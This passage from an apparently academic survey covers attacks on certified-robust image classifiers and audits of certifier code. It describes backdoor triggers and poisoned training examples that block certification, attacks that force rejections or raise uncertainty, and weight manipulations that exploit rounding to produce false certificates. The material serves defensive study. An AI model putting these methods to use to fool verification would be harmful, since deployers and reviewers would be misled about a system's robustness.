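An attacker can cause rejections without touching the training data or the model. Suppose a classifier rejects everything within 0.5 of its boundary, and a clean input lies 1.2 from the boundary. Moving the input by 0.7 causes a rejection, but the attacker must move it by more than 1.7 to cause a wrong answer. Widening the rejected band to 1 on each side raises the distance needed for a wrong answer to 2.2, but lowers the distance needed for a rejection to 0.2. In any globally robust classifier, a straight line from a correctly classified input to a misclassified one passes through the rejected region, so causing a rejection always takes a smaller change than causing an error.

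On MNIST at radius 0.3, attacks made the adversarially trained network with CPR fail on only 3.9% of images when rejections of perturbed images didn't count as errors, and on at least 87.7% when they did. CPR's consistency radius was 0.1, a third of the attack radius, so an attacker could move most digits close enough to the decision boundary for CPR to reject them.

For a Lipschitz-certified classifier, published figures already give an upper limit on how often an attacker can turn a right answer into a rejection, because a change of size r reduces the certified radius by at most r. Suppose a deployer of the largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues requires a certificate at 36/255. An attacker with a budget of 36/255 can then turn right answers into rejections on at most 13.1% of the images, the drop in VRA between 36/255 and 72/255. With a budget of 72/255, the limit is 25.9%, the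 drop between 36/255 and 108/255. Neither budget is large enough to give any of these images a certified wrong answer.

Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an underconfidence attack, which makes a model appear unsure of all its predictions, and classes it as a threat to availability. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that an attacker can also make a confidence threshold less reliable without changing any predicted labels. The attack lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises its confidence in wrong ones, so the threshold accepts more of the wrong predictions.

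### Backdoors against certifiers

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attackers who can influence training. The attacker either supplies the finished network, as a subcontractor might, or adds a small number of examples to the training data. The network then behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but its robustness cannot be certified on inputs that contain a trigger known only to the attacker. In the experiments, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image.

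The certifiers in this study use bound propagation and stay sound throughout. The table shows the share of test images for which they certified a prediction, right or wrong. The added examples amounted to 1% of the original training data.

| Data and training | Attacker's access | ε (ℓ∞) | Certified, clean | Certified, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training | Supplies the network | 0.03 | 95.7% | 7.8% |
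| MNIST, certified training | Supplies the network | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | Adds examples | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | Adds examples | 0.02 | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| MNIST, certified training | Adds examples | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs, certified training | Adds examples | 0.005 | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The networks in the first two rows stayed 98.6% accurate on images with the trigger, so nearly all the forced rejections replaced correct answers. An unattacked network certified 94.8% of clean images at a radius of 0.05, only 0.7 points more than the attacked one, so a buyer who tested the network on clean images would have little reason to suspect an attack.

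In one setting, the added examples caused errors instead of rejections. With certified training at a radius of 0.05, the network still certified 93.6% of the images with the trigger. But accuracy on these images averaged 8.8% over the five radii tested, so it was at most 44% at this one. At least 49% of the triggered images therefore got a wrong label with a valid certificate, and a deployer who watched only the rejection rate would not have noticed.

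Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect on the whole system with a simple formula. If the classifier rejects a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

A person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image, so the second term can dominate. The network in the table's second row rejects 5.9% of clean images. If one input in ten carries the trigger, the rejection rate rises to 15.3% and human reviewers have 2.6 times as much work. If every input carries it, they have 17 times as much. The same problem arises when the fallback is a slower certifier, such as the full smoothing certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues run whenever their proxy rejects an input. If the fallback is a simpler and less accurate model, the attack lowers accuracy instead of increasing the workload.

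Lorenz and colleagues give two examples. A small sticker on a traffic sign could force the driver of every passing self-driving car to take over. If an app store uses a certified malware detector, an attacker could put the trigger into a widely used software library. Every app containing the library would then need manual review, which could delay updates for everyone.

They also tried three existing defences against backdoors on MNIST. The first removes the least active neurons and retrains the rest on clean data. After they removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, the certified share of images with the trigger rose from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. The other two, Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection, did not detect the backdoor. Both look for signs that a trigger pushes images towards one particular class, and this trigger has no target class.

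The experiments used small networks because the certifiers work poorly on large ones. On a larger traffic-sign network, the certified share at a radius of 0.003 fell from 50% to 32%. Lorenz and colleagues did not test Lipschitz-certified classifiers. A small Lipschitz constant would limit how far a trigger can reduce the margin, but adding the white square to a black background changes the image by 4 in ℓ2 norm, more than twice the 1.58 radius that Leino and colleagues used for MNIST.

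Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just the rejections expected on clean data. They also call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a model to abstain. The VRA at a larger radius is one such guarantee, but it covers only small changes to ordinary inputs.

### Higher robust accuracy with a worse order of rejection

A classifier that rejects at low confidence also needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when under attack. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared adversarial training methods on this point in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* and found that some raise robust accuracy but make the classifier worse at rejecting wrong answers before right ones.

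Their main measure, AUGRC, averages the share of inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It depends on both accuracy and the order of rejection. If a classifier with error rate e rejected all its mistakes first, its AUGRC would be e²/2, and any excess over that reflects bad ordering. The table applies this to CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, with basic data augmentation. TRADES and IKL-AT are training methods that keep a network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

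| Method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC (×100) | AUGRC with perfect order (derived) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training but worse at ranking which images to reject first. Its AUGRC, averaged over clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation, is also slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85. Low coverage is another sign of confident mistakes. With error limited to 5%, three of the best earlier methods could classify only 18% to 26% of attacked images.

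Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), shown in the last row of the table. For each class c, the network outputs a number α_c, equal to 1 plus the non-negative evidence for that class. The class probability is α_c divided by the sum of these numbers over all classes, and the model rejects an input if its probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the α_c most, and the loss penalises that change. Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT was 71.8% accurate with an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.3% and 7.68 for the best earlier compromise. By the calculation in the table, EV-AT orders rejections about as well as standard adversarial training and gains mainly in accuracy.

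EV-AT gives no certificate. Its supporting theorem bounds the change in each class probability by a factor of e^(2ρ) if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, but training does not guarantee any value of ρ for a new image. The evaluation used attacks designed to change the label, so it does not show how easily an attacker could make the model reject images it classifies correctly.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results on that question in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They measured the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach by perturbing an image, and found that adversarial training narrows it. The two findings are compatible because a model may be more confident in some mistakes than in many right answers even when an attacker has little power to change its confidence.

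### When a refusal is better than an error

The usual defence of not penalising rejection is that an operator can see refusals and plan for them, whereas a wrong answer looks like any other. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information from a certification method that a user can act on. A sudden rise in rejections can reveal an attack, and the operator can add reviewers or block the source. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) shows, in a simple model where people manipulate the one feature a classifier sees, that the option to abstain never makes things worse if the decision-maker uses it optimally, however large the penalty for abstaining.

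That result does not cover a badly chosen rejection rule, and a refusal alone does not show whether the cause was an attack, a loose bound, an ambiguous image or even the operator. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to be unsure about selected groups of people, without losing accuracy elsewhere, and use that uncertainty as an excuse to deny them service. An attacker may also gain from the fallback. In systems that pass difficult inputs to one of several experts, *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that send cases to an inaccurate expert, or to an associate who is paid for each one.

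How much harm a rejection does depends largely on who bears the consequences. In a biometric login, someone who alters their own photograph and is rejected mainly inconveniences themselves, and a real user can fall back on a second factor. It is reasonable to assume that rejection is harmless there, and also when checking a large archive if nobody is waiting for the answers. That assumption is poor when many people share a limited fallback. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient's data, so an attacker who raises the model's uncertainty could overload the hospital with unnecessary work. App-store review has the same weakness, and so does content moderation if attackers can upload faster than reviewers can read.

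Researchers disagree about how much of a problem rejection is for self-driving vehicles. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* holds that a vehicle can handle cautious rejections by stopping safely. Chen and colleagues use the same application to argue that rejection is a burden, since a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to adjust its speed. A single safe stop is clearly better than a misread sign, but if one sticker stops every car that passes, the stops become a hazard, and the rejection rate under attack matters as much as the error rate.

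## Audits of certifiers: machine-checked code and rounding errors

Unlike an attacker who forces rejections, a faulty certifier can issue false certificates, so the classifier answers where it should have returned ⊥. The theorem behind a GloRo Net is about real numbers, but the program that decides whether to accept an input can depart from the theorem in three ways. Its code may not match the formula. Rounding may distort the certifier's own calculation, for instance by making a Lipschitz constant too small. Rounding also changes the network's scores, so the network no longer computes exactly the function in the theorem.

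Computers round because they store numbers with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in float32 and 1 in the 64-bit format, float64. Subtracting before adding gives 1 in float32 too, so the order of operations also matters.

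### Faults in the GloRo code

Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the program that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo Nets. One fault made the program mishandle ties. To compute the ⊥ score, it should have compared the top class with all the others, but it left out every class whose score equalled the top score. With scores of 4, 4 and 1, it compared the first class only with the third, so it could certify an input exactly on the boundary between the first two. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the program certified the input at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent.

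The second fault was in the power method, which estimates spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to the length of a vector before rescaling it. If a layer has very small weights, this addition is large compared with the true length, and the estimate comes out too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled its layers, which hardly changed its true Lipschitz constants. The program then reported a VRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified. The third fault appeared with even smaller weights, for which rounding made the computed Lipschitz constants exactly zero, a value that certifies everything.

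Someone who publishes a network could use the last two faults to make it look far more robust than it is. The faults matter much less for honestly trained networks. On three such networks, a sound certifier accepted only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than the GloRo code.

Other certifying software has faults too. In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the organisers settle some disagreements between tools by majority vote because nobody knows the right answers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) built test cases with known answers, for example networks whose first layers map the whole ball to a single point, and used them to find a coding error and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers. But a test case that is robust cannot reveal a false certificate. *On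 the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

### A certifier checked in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies what each routine must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the code meets those guarantees.

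The certifier works in two stages. The first runs once per network and computes an upper bound K*_ij on how fast the difference between the scores of classes i and j can change. The second runs for every prediction and uses only the scores, the radius ε and these bounds. It applies the tighter GloRo test, in which the top class j must lead every other class i by more than K*_ij · ε.

A tie always fails this test. Dafny proved that the first stage produces valid bounds. It also proved that if the bounds are valid and the second stage accepts, the network is locally robust at every input that produces those scores.

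The proof takes a few facts from linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of spectral norms. It covers only networks with fully connected ReLU layers and no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), and it assumes the network computes with real numbers.

Dafny stores each number as a fraction with as many digits as necessary, so the certifier's own arithmetic does not round to a fixed format. Most square roots are not fractions, so the program uses upper bounds from Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. For √2, a first guess of 2 leads to 1.5, 1.417 and 1.41422, all slightly too large.

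Exact fractions prevent an attack that Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) demonstrated in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Rounding can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and they searched for adversarial examples between the two. On an MNIST network, they succeeded up to 15% of the time when they also measured the attack's size with ordinary rounding, and less often when they used a proper upper bound on its size. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a general solution because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. In some cases, the attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks lower and upper bounds through every step.

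### Bounding a spectral norm from above

The first stage needs an upper bound on the spectral norm of each layer's matrix W. The power method approaches this norm from below, because it measures how much W stretches a single vector v. If the estimate is 10% too low, the certified radius is about 11% too large.

Running the method until the estimates stop changing does not fully solve the problem. If W stretches two directions almost equally, v turns so slowly that the estimates may seem to have settled. The method can also miss the right direction. If it starts at (0, 1) on a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, its estimate stays at 1, half the true norm. A random start makes this very unlikely but does not rule it out, which a proof requires.

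Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, a method from Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

W₀ = W, W_{k+1} = W_kᵀW_k, and ‖W‖ ≤ (‖W_n‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ).

‖W_n‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Dafny proof assumes two properties of spectral norms: a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its Frobenius norm, and each multiplication squares the spectral norm. Taking n square roots at the end undoes the squaring. The bound tightens because the Frobenius norm combines the matrix's stretch in every direction, and repeated squaring makes the largest stretch dominate.

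For the matrix in the example, whose norm is 2, the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. If Gram iteration stops early, the classifier rejects more inputs than necessary, but no certificate becomes false. In one test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in under 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000.

To keep the numbers manageable, the Dafny program rescales each matrix and cuts its entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds an upper bound on the part it cut off. On a laptop, the certifier gave these results:

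| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Time to compute bounds | Clean accuracy | Coverage | VRA | Selective accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 99.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 77.9% |

Certifying a prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, coverage was only 1.72 percentage points below the share of images that withstood several attacks, so the certifier rejected few images unnecessarily. The CIFAR-10 network was much less accurate than the 2021 GloRo Net, which used convolutions and unverified code and reached a VRA of 58.4% at about the same radius.

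### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny certifier calculates exactly, but the scores it receives come from a network that rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the same three networks and found that a Lipschitz bound does not always leave enough room to absorb the rounding, even though it usually overstates how far the margin can fall.

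For each network, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs. In each pair, the certifier accepts the first input, but the float32 network assigns a different class to the second, which lies within the certified radius of the first. The radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and even the largest is about 2,000 times smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The search produced the certified inputs by moving test images almost onto the decision boundary. With a 16-bit format, float16, it found counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009.

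Murray then looked for false certificates that would matter in practice. For every test image certified at the standard radius, he used an attack to search for another ordinary image within that radius that the network classifies differently. The attack found none for the three naturally trained networks. It could have missed some, but float32 rounding errors in these networks are very small, and most certified images pass the test by a wide margin.

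The result changes if an adversary controls the weights. Murray altered each network to make its rounding errors far larger, by a factor of about a million on MNIST, while barely changing its outputs in exact arithmetic. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the Dafny certifier accepted 9,549 of its 10,000 test predictions. The search found false certificates for 24 of these images. It found 204 on Fashion MNIST, or 2.5% of the certified images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the natural ones because it does not check their rounding errors.

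A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this problem. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so the rate of change has no useful upper limit.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the precision a machine uses or the order in which it performs operations. All the verifiers they tested missed these differences.

### An acceptance test that allows for rounding

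Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂ be the margin of class j over class i that the float32 network actually produces at x. The corrected test accepts class j if, for every i,

m̂ > K*_ij · ε + E_x + E_ball.

E_x bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E_ball bounds this for every input within ε of x. The exact margin at x is therefore at least m̂ − E_x. Moving to another input x′ in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most K*_ij · ε, and rounding at x′ can lower it by at most E_ball more. If m̂ − E_x − K*_ij · ε − E_ball is positive, the float32 network predicts class j at x′ too.

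Suppose K*_ij = 2 and ε = 0.141, and the observed margin is 0.50. The rounding terms below are invented, but in the second row they are about as large relative to K*_ij · ε as on CIFAR-10:

| Test | K*_ij · ε | E_x | E_ball | Required margin | Result at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rounding terms | 0.282 | – | – | 0.282 | Accepts |
| With worst-case rounding terms | 0.282 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.582 | Rejects |
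| With measured rounding terms | 0.282 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.472 | Accepts |

In the second row, the exact margin could be as low as 0.35 at x and 0.068 at x′. Rounding could then lower the computed margin at x′ to −0.082, which would change the class.

To calculate the two terms, the certifier works through the network layer by layer, tracking how large the values can become and how far rounding can have moved them. If rounding has moved the values by at most D before a layer, it has moved them by at most αD + β after it. The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, and β bounds the rounding error that the layer adds, which grows with the size of the values. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold, because the error formulas don't hold after an overflow.

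These limits are based on the worst case at every layer. The third row of the table uses a tighter method that also runs the network in float64. The difference between the two runs measures the float32 rounding at x, and the float64 run supplies the actual sizes of the values. Murray proposes this method for testing a network before deployment, but the theorem holds for any single input, so a classifier that can do both runs could also use the method to decide whether to answer.

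### What the correction costs

The table shows coverage on each full test set, counting both right and wrong predictions. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per particle collision, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | ε | Without rounding terms | Worst-case terms | Measured terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
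| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, widest network | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Worst-case rounding terms reduced coverage by 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by at most about six elsewhere. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which averages about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 images and 35 times for EMNIST images. On average, the rounding terms were 1.09 times as large as the Lipschitz term K*_ij · ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times as large on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference in coverage loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only 1.2 points.

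The stricter test also filters out mistakes. On CIFAR-10, selective accuracy (VRA divided by coverage) is 78% without the rounding terms and 90% with worst-case ones. Most of the additional answers it rejects are probably sound, though, since the search found no false certificates between ordinary images at this radius.

The corrected certifier rejected all the counterexamples Murray found, and it accepted nothing from the altered networks at the standard radii. With float64 networks it lost no coverage, so a deployer who can tolerate the slower format can avoid the coverage loss on CIFAR-10. With float16 it certified nothing, which is a concern for very large networks because they often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Many processors add up 16-bit products in 32 bits, which reduces the error, but the theory does not yet account for this.

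Murray also sped up the first stage by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error. Computing the CIFAR-10 bounds took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and the results agreed with the exact bounds to about ten digits.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a bound-propagation verifier that can account for rounding in the network. As published, its float32 version reached a VRA of 90.5% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on each of the other four image datasets. It performs the whole analysis in float32, so its own rounding errors build up.

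Murray therefore compared the new certifier with a modified ERAN that runs the analysis in float64 and counts only part of the network's float32 rounding. This favours ERAN. So does the choice of attack, since ERAN had to cover only an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball. On the other hand, all the networks had GloRo training, which suits the Lipschitz test. The table shows VRA:

| Dataset | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, worst-case terms | Lipschitz, measured terms | ERAN, exact | ERAN, float32 (modified) |
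|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

In exact arithmetic, ERAN achieves a higher verified robust accuracy (VRA) on CIFAR-10 than the Lipschitz certifier, but it loses over nine tenths of that VRA when it allows for float32 rounding. ERAN adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply across the width and depth of the network. The Lipschitz certifier adds only one allowance to each margin. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

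### Which parts a machine has checked

The two certifiers have different gaps. Murray proved the rounding theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but wrote the certifier itself in Python, and there is no proof that the Python code correctly implements the theory.

| Part | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Dafny checked the code | Rocq checked the theorem, not the Python code |
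| Spectral-norm bounds | Dafny checked the code | Rocq checked the algorithm, not the Python code |
| Rounding in the network | Outside the proof | Rocq checked the theory |
| Systems that replace very small numbers with zero | Outside the proof | Written proof only |

The Rocq proof also takes the existence of the spectral norm and nine of its standard properties as axioms. The last row of the table matters in practice because TensorFlow, a common system for running networks, replaces very small float32 numbers with zero. Murray avoided this in the experiments, and the written proof shows that it would add almost nothing to the float32 error terms.

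Murray used AI tools to develop the Rocq proofs and write the Python certifier. Rocq checks every step of a proof whoever wrote it, so a reader mainly has to confirm that the definitions, axioms and theorems say what they should. Rocq does not check the Python code. With the rounding terms left out, that code exactly reproduced the Dafny certifier's results on the three original networks, but this comparison did not test the code for the rounding terms, which relies on manual review. Murray suggests addressing this by generating the program directly from the Rocq development.

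Even a correct certifier can analyze the wrong network, for example if the exported copy handles the edges of an image differently from the network in use. *TorchLean* addresses this by using one Lean definition of the network both to run it and to check its certificates.
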